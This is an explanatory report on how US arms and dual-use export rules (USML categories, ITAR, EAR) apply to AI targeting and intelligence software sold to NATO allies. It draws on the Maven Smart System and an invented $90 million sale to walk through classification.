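# How arms export rules apply to AI targeting and intelligence software sold to allies

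## AI targeting software and the rules on selling arms

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to sort information and recommend targets, assessments or actions to human decision-makers. Armed forces use these systems to search drone video for vehicles, combine reports from many sensors on one map and draft intelligence assessments. Many buy them from companies in allied countries. These sales can be subject to export controls, the national laws under which a government decides who abroad may receive weapons, militarily useful goods and the know-how behind them.

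Governments wrote those laws mainly with hardware in mind. An official can count missiles in a depot, read their serial numbers and notice when one is missing. When someone copies software, nothing goes missing. Software also changes with every update, and banks, airlines or hospitals use much of it too.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees that engineers gradually enriched with knowledge of the field. Developers now train models on large bodies of data instead of writing the rules by hand. This matters for export because a trained model comes with a file of learned numbers and the data used to train it, which a rule set never had, and either can be sent abroad without the rest of the program.

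### From sensor data to a human decision

The Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, is one of the most widely sold examples of AI targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Google was the first contractor and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

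The first step is collecting data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and social media posts among the sources. In the detection step, a model trained on labelled pictures marks the places in a new picture that resemble, say, a missile launcher. Data fusion then joins that mark to other records. If a drone camera picks up a probable launcher at a road junction, and a receiver catches a military radio transmission from the same junction ten minutes later, the software can link both to one object on the map.

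The software uses the fused picture to nominate targets, which means proposing a person, object or place for attack. An officer reviews each proposal and accepts or rejects it. According to Sandboxx, after an approval Maven also identifies nearby weapons that could carry out the strike, passes on the order and helps assess the damage afterwards.

AI targeting software mainly makes the work faster. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the manual process as slow and prone to error at every stage, from collecting data to "seeking permission, matching munitions, and granting permission" (quoted in Army Times, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). They said the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira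 and Probasco, 2026), from the same centre, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison doesn't include error rates for either team.

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives more recent figures in an account summarised by GZERO Media (2026). More than 179 data feeds now run into Maven. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the US military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds over 24 hours. "Process" is a loose term, so the figure is not necessarily a count of strikes, or even of nominations. Manson worries that as the pace rises, the people at the end of the chain are losing their ability to check one source against another.

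Human operators distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf writes that decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition. The software may propose a person as a target, but an operator decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the same distinction. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. With decision support, the ICRC stresses, humans make the decision and stay legally responsible for it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Although the definition requires a human to decide, how much an officer can verify in the seconds available depends on the buyer's staffing and habits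 as much as on the product.

Such software also does more than targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) lists routing forces, allocating supplies and generating possible courses of action among the software's tasks. The paper also names Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which consolidate battlefield sensor data. A single platform may handle both spare parts and target lists, so it is hard to tell from the code alone whether a company is exporting a military item.

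### Who sells to whom

The clearest case of a sale to allies is NATO's purchase of a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's software, finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence fusion and targeting among the system's purposes. It says the purchase took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

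NATO moved quickly partly because it held no competition. A representative of the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, told Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir as the sole source and that Maven was already active in nine NATO nations. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* noted at the time that NATO did not disclose the price. The figure of $480 million is for a different deal, the five-year contract that the US Army awarded in 2024.

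The system then spread across NATO headquarters. In January 2026 staff of NATO's rapid deployable corps in Italy, which was leading the alliance's reaction force, completed a Maven course, according to NRDC-ITA (2026). A Norfolk admiral told Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the software by mid-March, and that the command at Norfolk was due to start receiving it in April or May. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

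Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November 2026, mentions only "initial" capability, but SHAPE's dated announcement is better evidence because SHAPE runs the system. Forces News also reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations can use Maven, that NATO expects to extend it to the whole organisation, and that all 32 member nations have access to it. Unlike the sale of a howitzer, this one sale to one customer has put the product within reach of 32 governments.

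National forces also buy Maven. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 to support military decision-making, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026) puts the contract at roughly $300 million over five years and names the seller as Palantir Technologies Poland. Because the contracting party is a local subsidiary, some of the cross-border transfer may happen inside the company, before the Polish ministry receives anything. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, and some European governments are looking for ways to do without Palantir.

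European companies also supply this market. Denmark's Systematic, through its German arm, sells NATO its SitaWare Headquarters software for commanding land forces. According to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control*, the 2024 contract covers installation at NATO sites, integration with NATO's command structures, user training and long-term support. SitaWare is not an AI targeting product as such, but it is sold in the same way, together with people who get the software working and maintain it. SHAPE lists models from France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta among those that NATO's Maven supports. An allied headquarters can therefore run a French model inside an American application, and both governments may have export rules that apply.

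### What exactly crosses the border

The application code, the part users see, consists of the map, the menus, the work queues and the connectors that pull data from other systems. It keeps growing after the sale. US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven project at SHAPE, says more than 50 applications were added to the system during 2025 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

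Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, describes four stages in producing them. Developers define the goal, acquire and prepare data, choose a machine-learning method, and train the model until its weights give good results. The underlying algorithms are mostly open source and widely shared. The weights hold what Brockmann calls the "knowledge" of the model, and they fit in a file that someone can copy in full.

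Training data, the material from stage two, is good evidence of a developer's intentions. Raw pictures can serve many purposes, but a set with boxes drawn around armoured vehicles and each box labelled by type is clearly suited to military use. Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes it easier to tell whether a model was built for a military product. Off-the-shelf data sets and general-purpose models give much weaker clues.

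Where the software is hosted, meaning whose computers it runs on, determines how much the buyer physically receives. The buyer can install everything on its own computers. David describes NATO's Maven as "NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres". Alternatively, the seller can keep the program and the weights on its own machines, and the buyer uses them over a network without ever holding a copy. Under both arrangements, updates fix faults, add functions and replace old weights, so after a year or two the buyer may be operating something quite different from what officials looked at when they approved the sale.

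Help from engineers is the last part and the easiest to overlook. When the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's exercise centre in Norway, prepared to adopt Maven, more than 100 people attended training, with separate versions for general users and developers. Palantir's developers helped staff there prepare material for a large exercise, and NATO's data engineers, programmers and analysts now develop the system with the company's. In US law, this kind of help with a defence item can count as a defence service, which needs approval even if no files are transferred.

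How much help a buyer needs is in dispute. In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Palantir's Louis Mosley responded to such concerns in an interview (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). He said that customers decide whether company staff take part at all, that many run the software alone, and that any staff would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country. Mosley was speaking for the seller, during a European argument about dependence on American technology. The NATO training only partly supports the claim that customers can run the software alone. It prepared selected staff to use Maven, and some of them to develop it, but Palantir's engineers were still among those building the system.

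Nearly all of this moves as data or in conversation. Export officials call these intangible transfers, and Brockmann notes that they are far less visible to the authorities than shipments. Customs officers have nothing physical to inspect, so investigators may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

### The rules in plain terms

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad, often for a stated purpose and with conditions. Whether an exporter needs one depends first on whether the item is on a munitions list, which covers military items, or a dual-use list, which covers items with both civil and military uses. In the United States, the State Department controls items on the United States Munitions List (USML) through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department controls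 dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Many countries base their export control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that agree on common entries. Its munitions list has separate entries for software and for technology. Technology here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and Brockmann thinks that algorithms, training data and finished models could all conceivably qualify. Software can be controlled because a list names it or because it was specially designed or modified for a listed item. Some states interpret that last test more strictly than others. Software and information already in the public domain are generally exempt.

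A catch-all control can require a licence for items that are not on a control list, depending on who will use them or for what. The international version that Brockmann describes applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and to military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. An ordinary sale to a NATO member meets neither condition, so whether software sold to allies needs a licence depends largely on whether it is listed.

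Two other instruments apply after delivery. An end-use promise is the buyer's written commitment about who will use the item and for what. Retransfer consent is the seller government's permission for the buyer to pass the item to another user or country, or to use it for another purpose. If an allied army promised to use a targeting program only for its own national defence and later wanted to lend it to a neighbour's army, it would normally have to ask the seller's government first. Both instruments depend on the buyer knowing when a transfer is taking place, which may be unclear with a shared network or a model that several partners have helped to train.

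Governments control arms exports for three main reasons. The first is to keep the technology away from adversaries and, often, to preserve a military or commercial lead. The second is to prevent misuse. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets criteria for judging whether an export risks contributing to grave violations of human rights or of the law of war, and the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "respect and ensure respect for" that law. The third is to maintain oversight, so that the seller's government still knows who holds the item and can object when something changes.

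Export rules give little guidance on misuse. Brockmann finds settled guidance on when to refuse exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none comparable for military AI. States have debated Lavender and similar systems for years without agreeing which uses call for special restriction. A licensing officer can apply the general treaty criteria to a targeting program, but has no agreed standard for how much human checking is enough or what error rate is too high.

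The aims can also conflict. A buyer that hosts the software in its own data centres, with its own staff, protects it well against outsiders and against pressure from the seller, but the seller's government then has little way to see how the buyer uses it.

### A worked example

An invented sale, which recurs at each later step from classification to withdrawal, makes these rules easier to follow. A US company agrees to sell a NATO member a $90 million package for its army's intelligence and targeting staff. The firm, the buyer and the contract are fictional. The package has five components:

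1. A data-fusion platform, which the company also sells to civilian firms.
2. A vehicle-recognition model, which the company began to develop under a Pentagon contract.
3. A module that analyses intercepted radio signals.
4. A commercial language model, reached online, that drafts target summaries.
5. Six engineers, who retrain the recognition model on the buyer's own data.

The components work together. For example, a drone films a column of vehicles on a forest road, and the recognition model marks four of them as probable rocket launchers. The signals module locates a military transmission on the same stretch of road. The platform combines the two findings on the map and proposes the launchers as targets. The language model then summarizes the record in one page, and an officer reads the summary and decides whether to approve the targets.

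These five items pose different problems for an exporter. The platform has civilian customers. The recognition model began with military funding, and its weights would fit on a portable drive. The signals module does a job that intelligence services do. The language model's weights may never leave its provider's servers, but the buyer sends secrets to those servers with every request. The engineers bring laptops and experience, and their work produces a new set of weights, made from an American model and an ally's data, that did not exist when the parties signed the contract.

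## Deciding whether the US munitions list covers the software

Before the American company in the invented sale can apply for a licence, it has to classify each part of the package itself. No official examines the code first. When an exporter complained that the government sometimes rejected such classifications, the State Department replied in the Federal Register (2016), the government's daily journal of rules, that exporters have to decide and "must do so correctly".

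If the US Munitions List (USML) covers an item, the company needs State Department approval even to sell it to an ally, unless an exemption applies. If the list doesn't cover it, the Commerce Department's dual-use rules normally apply.

### The order of review

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* sets out the steps for checking an item against the list. The exporter uses the item's general character to pick a category, such as military electronics, then tries to match the item's functions to an entry in that category. Some entries name a thing, such as "Tanks". Others cover only things "specially designed" for some purpose, which the exporter must determine with a further test. Each category also has an entry for the technical data and defence services directly related to its items.

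The *Specially Designed FAQs* from BIS, Commerce's export bureau, tell exporters to always start with the munitions list. They also warn that exporters may have to apply the "specially designed" test three times, once under State's rules and twice under Commerce's.

Three principles matter for software. First, State explained in 2016 that an item outside every entry on the list is not a defence article, the legal term for anything on the list. No catch-all rule covers other items that look military. Second, under the *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the intended use after export is not by itself a factor. A spreadsheet program therefore stays off the list even when it is sold to an artillery regiment. Third, a listed item remains under State's control after someone builds it into an unlisted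 product, so a delivery that contains one listed module may need State's approval.

### What "specially designed" means

An item can meet the test in two ways, according to the eCFR's *Specially designed*. Its development may have given it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. Or it may be a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a defence article. The second route is very wide, and five exceptions narrow it. One is for screws, wire and similar small hardware. The other four can matter for software:

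- State has already ruled that the item belongs to Commerce.
- The item does the same job, with the same performance and equivalent form and fit, as one used in a product that has reached production and is not on the list.
- The developer knew during development that the item was for use with both listed and unlisted products.
- The developer made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

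An exporter who relies on either of the last two needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. A start-up that always meant to sell to hospitals as well as armies, but never wrote this down, cannot rely on either. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a developer can't avoid it by deliberately not finding out.

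State confirmed in the 2016 Federal Register notice that these exceptions can apply to software but not to whole systems. The regulations define a system as a combination of parts, software or equipment that operate together to perform a function. Fusion code sold as a download might therefore qualify for an exception, while the same code sold as part of a working command post, with servers and radios, might not. The command post is on the list only if it has properties peculiarly responsible for a listed function, but the company can no longer rule that out just by showing that it has civilian customers.

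Modifying software for one customer can also change whether the list covers it. "Development" includes modifying an existing design. In 2016 State confirmed that commercial imaging equipment modified for a military user is a different item from the original. If State applied the same reasoning to software, a version with extra functions for one army would need its own classification.

### Target recognition in sensors and drones

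The eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, in its July 2026 text, mentions target recognition several times, always as a feature of equipment. In Category XI, on military electronics, paragraph (a)(3)(xxii) covers radar that automatically recognises targets by their structure (for example, "tank versus car") with a resolution finer than 0.3 metres. Paragraph (a)(8) covers unattended ground sensors that automatically detect and classify targets, but only if they also form their own network and work out their own positions.

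Category XII deals with fire control, lasers and imaging. Its paragraph (c)(6)(iii) covers multispectral imaging systems that provide "automated classification or identification of military or intelligence targets". Multispectral systems compare several bands of light. The entry is part of a group for infrared imaging systems. The State Department explained in 2016 that this group covers systems with an infrared imager, whether or not they produce a picture a person can view.

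Category VIII(h)(12) lists drone flight control and vehicle management systems with swarming capability. The drones must interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to changing threats or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". The entry concerns the systems that run the aircraft, and a headquarters program that gives an officer a ranked list of buildings does not perform any of these functions.

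So the same recognition model is part of a listed system when it is built into a multispectral infrared camera on a drone, but it matches none of these entries when it sorts archived photographs from many sources on an office server.

Category XII(c)(3) comes closer to covering the second case. It applies to electro-optical systems for reconnaissance, surveillance, target detection or target acquisition that are specially designed for listed articles or for a "military end user", a term that includes armed forces and intelligence services. The State Department chose that test because it could not give objective technical criteria for separating military from civilian products in this group. A system developed for both military and civilian users is not covered if documents from the time of development prove it. Without those documents, military use counts against the exporter unless the State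 Department rules otherwise. A seller can still argue that an image-analysis program sold alone is software that works on pictures, not an electro-optical system, but that argument is weaker if the program is bundled with cameras.

Stand-alone target-nomination software therefore seems to have no entry of its own, at least when it takes in data from many sources and gives a person a list of targets. Three other entries in Category XI can still cover such a program because of the weapons it connects to, its source of funding or the signals it analyses.

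### Command systems and Pentagon money

Paragraph (a)(5)(i) of Category XI covers command, control, communications and intelligence systems "specially designed to integrate, incorporate, network, or employ defense articles". Those defence articles must be in entries that do not themselves use the words "specially designed". Howitzers, tanks and fighters count because the list simply names them, but a drone listed because it was specially designed to carry a defence article does not. A software platform that only shows drone video may therefore fall outside the entry, while one built to send fire missions to howitzers is probably covered.

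Paragraph (a)(7) covers developmental electronic equipment or systems that the Department of Defense funds under contracts dated 1 July 2015 or later. It excludes items already in production, items that the State Department has ruled are under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, and items that the contract identifies as developed for both civil and military applications. These exclusions do not apply to items named in another entry on the list.

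In 2016 the State Department explained that the matching entries in Category XII cover equipment the government funds, even partly, while it is in development, because the government cannot describe equipment that doesn't exist yet. One sentence in the funding document stating that an item is being developed for both civil and military applications removes it from these entries. The contract should not specify which department has jurisdiction. Some commenters doubted that contracting officers would cooperate, but State answered that the Pentagon had put substantial effort into educating them.

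A company can therefore settle much of a recognition model's export status years before any foreign buyer appears, by asking for that sentence when it signs the contract. A company that didn't ask has to show that development has ended. The regulations describe production in terms of commodities on an assembly line, and their definition of a commodity excludes software. A product can receive reliability improvements and feature enhancements and still count as in production, but a new version that changes basic performance or capability is in development until it enters production. Retraining a model to find rocket launchers that it used to miss could plausibly count as either a feature enhancement or a change in basic capability.

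Whether a model on its own counts as "electronic equipment or systems" is also debatable. If it doesn't, the exporter still has to ask whether it is software directly related to such equipment or systems.

### The temporary rule on intelligence software

Category XI(b) is the closest the list comes to an entry for intelligence software, and the word "software" is in it only temporarily. The entry covers electronic systems, equipment or software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect, survey, monitor or exploit the electromagnetic spectrum, or "analyze and produce information from" it. It also covers tools for counteracting such activities. It applies only to items the list doesn't name elsewhere.

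On 1 July 2014 the State Department published a rewrite of Category XI, which took effect on 30 December. The department meant to make paragraph (b) clearer without changing its reach, but the new text mentioned only systems and equipment and dropped the words about analysing and producing information. The department then realised that exporters might read the paragraph to exclude some intelligence-analytics software that, in its view, had remained on the list. On 2 July 2015, about six months after the rewrite took effect, it restored the missing words and added "software", using a power to modify the regulations temporarily while it worked on a long-term solution.

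The temporary wording was due to expire on 29 December 2015. The State Department's *Continued Temporary Modification of Category XI of the United States Munitions List* (2018) records extensions to August 2017, August 2018 and August 2019. The last of these was meant to give the department time to revise the whole category. It had asked for public comments in February 2018 and was drafting a proposal. Further rules extended the wording until 30 August 2026.

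Two days before that deadline, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it again, to 30 August 2028. The department says it is still reviewing the list with other agencies. Between extensions, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) revised Category XI entries on counter-jamming equipment and antennas, but the wording of paragraph (b) is still temporary under the 2026 rule.

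The 2026 rule contains text that will replace the current wording on 30 August 2028 unless State acts again. The new text omits "software" and the phrase about analysing and producing information. After eleven years of extensions, another is the safest guess. Without one, a five-year support contract signed in December 2026 would outlast the current wording by more than three years.

If the words did lapse, the State Department could still argue that the list covers analysis software. "Exploit" remains in the entry and may well include analysis, and the category separately covers software directly related to listed intelligence systems. A company selling an analysis program that runs on ordinary servers and is not tied to a particular receiver would have the best case that its product had left the list.

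### What counts as coming from the electromagnetic spectrum

The entry doesn't define which inputs count as coming from the electromagnetic spectrum, but there is little doubt that radio intercepts do. A program that takes in recorded transmissions, identifies the type of radio and estimates the sender's position produces information from the spectrum.

It is harder to decide whether XI(b) covers image-analysis software, and the arguments on either side are not decisive. Light is electromagnetic radiation, so on a literal reading a program that finds trucks in drone photographs qualifies too. But Category XII regulates imaging in detail, with thresholds for range, resolution and wavelength that would matter much less if XI(b) covered every image-analysis tool made for intelligence work. The opposing argument is that XI(b) is meant to cover what other entries leave out.

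A phone company's call records show which numbers were in contact, when, and through which mast. The calls travelled partly by radio, but the records are business documents about those calls. The entry applies "regardless of transmission medium", which most naturally means that it covers tapping a cable as well as intercepting a radio signal. Those words would need a broader reading to cover a billing database.

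The case for coverage is weakest when the software works on written reports. An informant's typed account was never a signal, except in the sense that every electronic document is one. A transcript of an intercepted call began as a signal, but someone else extracted the information before the software received it. If the entry covered software that works on anything originally derived from a signal, its reference to the spectrum would exclude almost nothing. It makes more sense to apply the entry to software that works on signals or on data taken directly from them.

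If a fusion platform reads all four kinds of input, the exporter has to look at why the developer made it. A tool built for an intelligence agency and later offered to banks has a much weaker case for staying off the munitions list than one whose early business plans named both kinds of customer.

### When decision support becomes fire control

Category XII(a)(1) consists of the words "Fire control systems". It has no technical threshold, and the "specially designed" test, with its exceptions, doesn't apply to it. In 2016 the State Department described a fire control system as a complex system that may also perform functions listed separately, such as laying weapons and tracking ordnance. Its example was a remote weapon station, which lets an operator aim and fire from inside a vehicle or building. The station is a fire control system if it has no integrated weapon, but a weapon system if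 a gun is attached.

Decision-support software has moved towards that example. Janes spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026, and Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the company's platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system "connects the firing circuit from sensor to effector" (the effector is whatever strikes the target). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet.

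A representative also described sending a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot then only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate targeting, within legal limits. These descriptions come from the seller, and the report gives no test results. Classification, though, depends more on what the company designed the software to do than on how well it works.

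In one arrangement, an officer reads the software's one-page summary on the rocket launchers on the forest road, approves the target and telephones an artillery battery, whose crew enters the coordinates by hand. The software has advised a person, so calling it fire control would stretch the term.

In another arrangement, once a user approves a target, the software sends the target's coordinates straight to the computer that aims the weapon, and someone at the weapon decides whether to fire. The company can argue that its product only relays coordinates and that the receiving computer does the fire control, since a radio carrying the same coordinates would not be a fire control system. Even if that argument succeeds, the command-system entry, XI(a)(5)(i), is a serious problem, and the company may still need State's approval. The list includes fire control computers for aircraft and combat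 vehicles without using the term "specially designed", so a system built to network with them meets that part of the entry.

If approval on the tablet itself completes the firing circuit, the product closely resembles State's weapon station without a gun. Human approval of the target doesn't help the exporter, because a human also operates the weapon station. The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on who decides, so it is a poor guide to the munitions list, where the connection to the weapon matters more.

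Configurable products are also difficult to classify, because a buyer may receive the software with its weapon connection switched off and turn that connection on years later. Because the delivered code already contains the function, the exporter would be wise to classify the product with the function included or remove it from the version it ships.

### Related software and help from engineers

Software without its own entry on the munitions list can still need approval as technical data. The regulations define technical data to include software "directly related to defense articles", as well as the information required to design, operate, maintain or modify those articles. They define software to include algorithms, logic flow and application programs. The software definition doesn't mention model weights or training data, but it could cover them because it says "includes but is not limited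 to". The definition of technical data excludes general scientific principles, basic marketing information and information in the public domain.

A model trained to run inside a listed infrared sensor is a clear case of directly related software. A program that receives pictures from such a sensor and fifty other sources is much more loosely related to it, and the definition gives no test for how close the relation must be.

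Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) takes a broad view, saying that a targeting engine may qualify as technical data if its algorithm "materially contributes to weapons deployment capability". That test isn't in the definition of technical data, and the firm cites no list entry for it. It is best read as a cautious lawyer's warning about how broadly State might interpret the rules. The firm also says that some military-adjacent products, such as satellite-image analytics, may fall under Commerce's jurisdiction.

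Help for foreigners has its own rules. The eCFR's *Defense service* gives three forms:

- assistance, including training, with the design, development, modification, operation or use of defence articles, among other activities
- supplying controlled technical data
- military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction and military advice

The US rules cover defence services whether they are provided in the United States or abroad. Repairing a program for a foreign customer is a defence service only if the program is a defence article, so work on unlisted software isn't covered. Military training of foreign forces is also a defence service, and its definition has no such condition. Showing clerks how to operate an unlisted program is unlikely to count as military training, but a course that teaches an army's staff to plan strikes with it might.

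It is unclear whether helping foreign governments with intelligence activities counts as a "defense service". The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this "a murky area" under the current definition. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition in July 2024, after reviewing which activities by Americans give a critical military or intelligence advantage without needing its approval. The proposal would have added consulting, according to the National Law Review (2024), and would have described certain intelligence services on the munitions list. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

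### Asking the State Department for a ruling

A company that is still unsure can ask for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a ruling on whether the list covers a product or service. This is the only official way to resolve the question. A company that skips it may have its licence application sent back. In the 2016 consultation, an exporter complained that Commerce had returned applications without action because the government wasn't sure which agency was responsible for them.

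The eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* describes how a company can ask the State Department whether the list covers its software. The company files form DS-4076 and need not register with State first. State consults the Defense and Commerce departments. They consider the product's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. For software, form means the design, logic flow and algorithms. Specifications and brochures count as evidence, so telling investors that a program shortens the "kill chain" could weaken a company's claim to State that it is office software.

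The State Department gives a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it hasn't decided after 45 days, the company may ask for faster handling, but the department still has no fixed deadline. A company that loses can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary, who answers within 30 days, and then to the Assistant Secretary. A slow ruling could use up much of a schedule as short as NATO's for Maven.

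A change to the list or a later ruling can supersede a ruling in the company's favour. The ruling is also based on the product as the company described it. The procedure sets no threshold for how much retraining requires a new request, so a cautious exporter would have to set its own.

State can also use the procedure to control an unlisted product. If the product gives a critical military or intelligence advantage that warrants control, State can place it in Category XXI, which holds such products until the proper category has an entry for them. Officials look at the product's function and performance and at how other countries control similar products.

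Having civilian customers would not necessarily keep targeting software off the list. In 2025 the State Department kept large autonomous underwater vehicles on it, although oceanographers and oil companies use some of them. The department used a threshold of 3,000 pounds, which it considered the smallest size that would allow significant weaponisation. Nobody has proposed an equally simple measure for software that nominates targets, which may be one reason the list still has no entry for it.

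### Classifying the invented sale

Applied to the $90 million package, the tests give answers of very uneven certainty.

| Part | Nearest entries | Probable answer | What is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-fusion platform | XI(a)(5)(i), XII(a)(1) | Basic version: Commerce | Whether links to howitzers, or to a firing circuit, make it a listed system |
| Vehicle-recognition model | XI(a)(7), XII(c)(6)(iii) | Depends on the Pentagon contract | Whether development has ended, and whether a model alone is a "system" |
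| Signals module | XI(b), XI(a)(4)(i) | State | Little, until August 2028 |
| Commercial language model | None | Commerce | Whether a version tuned for this army is a new item |
| Six engineers | XI(d), XII(f) | State, for any work on listed parts | Whether retraining the recognition model is such work |

The signals module is the easiest to classify because it does intelligence work on intercepted radio transmissions, which XI(b) describes. If the company sells it together with receivers, XI(a)(4)(i) may apply first. That entry covers systems that intercept, identify or locate emissions to provide immediate threat recognition or targeting.

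To classify the platform, the company should find its early marketing plans. If the intended customers included banks and airlines as well as armies, the basic code has a good claim to an exception from the munitions list. The company should review the connectors written for this buyer separately. A connector that sends fire missions to howitzers, for example, has no obvious civilian equivalent.

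Whether the list covers the recognition model depends on facts that the company's lawyers can look up. XI(a)(7) would not apply if the Pentagon had signed the contract in 2014, or if the contract dates from 2021 and mentions civil uses. If the 2021 contract doesn't mention civil uses and engineers are still improving the model's basic performance, the company should assume that the State Department has jurisdiction or ask for a ruling. It should also check whether the developers used classified pictures, because Categories XI and XII both list components being developed using classified information, whatever their function.

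No entry on the munitions list describes the language model. It also fits the general-purpose exception if documents show that its provider developed it for general use. Whether the engineers' work is controlled depends on which component they work on. Helping the buyer operate the signals module is a defence service. Retraining the recognition model is also a defence service if that model is a defence article, in which case the new weights may be controlled too.

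The company can use one State licence for both the listed items and any Commerce items that the buyer will use in or with them, provided that the purchase documents include the Commerce items. Those items remain under Commerce's jurisdiction for any later transaction, so the company still has to record which items fall under which department.

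## Checking US dual-use controls and general-purpose models

The US munitions list probably doesn't cover the basic data-fusion platform or the commercial language model in the hypothetical $90 million sale. Both still fall under the Commerce Department's dual-use rules, the EAR, so the company must check whether it needs a licence to sell them to a NATO army.

### The Commerce Control List

The Commerce Department assigns each entry on its Commerce Control List an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN starts with a digit from 0 to 9 for the category, followed by a letter for the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. For example, ECCN 3D611 covers software in Category 3, electronics.

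The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* sets out the order of review. Exporters first check the "600 series", which describes military items that the State Department used to control. A matching 600-series entry takes precedence over a matching ordinary dual-use entry. If no 600-series entry fits, exporters check the rest of the list. Software that matches no entry is EAR99, the class for items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't name.

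For targeting software, the 600-series entries to check first are 3A611 and 3D611. 3A611 covers electronic systems specially designed for a military application, if no munitions-list category describes them. 3D611 covers software specially designed to develop, produce, operate or maintain those systems. A company can reasonably argue that a program running on ordinary office servers falls outside both entries, because the servers aren't military electronics. The argument is weaker if the company sells the program as part of a working command post.

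Most 600-series items need a licence for every country except Canada, although an exception for close allies can replace the individual licence if the parties meet its conditions. EAR99 software usually needs no licence for an ally, but it may need one for a prohibited user, use or destination.

### The expired control on image-analysis software

In January 2020 Commerce began to require licences for software much like the tools the six engineers in the invented sale would use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created ECCN 0D521. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite and aerial pictures. Officials had concluded that such software might provide a significant military or intelligence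 advantage. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, including other NATO allies.

The control applied only to software that did all of the following:

- gave users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples
- made the positive examples more alike by normalising their scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network on those examples
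- used the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns

The definition was narrow enough that software could fall outside it if customers labelled pictures in a separate program or if the developer left out the rotation step. The control also didn't extend to the underlying technology, according to Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for the US laboratory's staff. In the invented sale, the control would not have covered the finished vehicle-recognition model, because the model has no labelling screen and trains nothing, but the engineers' retraining tools might have met all four conditions.

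Commerce had put the software in a temporary class, which lasts one year unless the department extends it. The United States also has to propose the item to an international control group, here the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the control a second time in January 2022. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), that used up the two ordinary extensions, and the bureau's under secretary had to find that any further one served national security or foreign policy.

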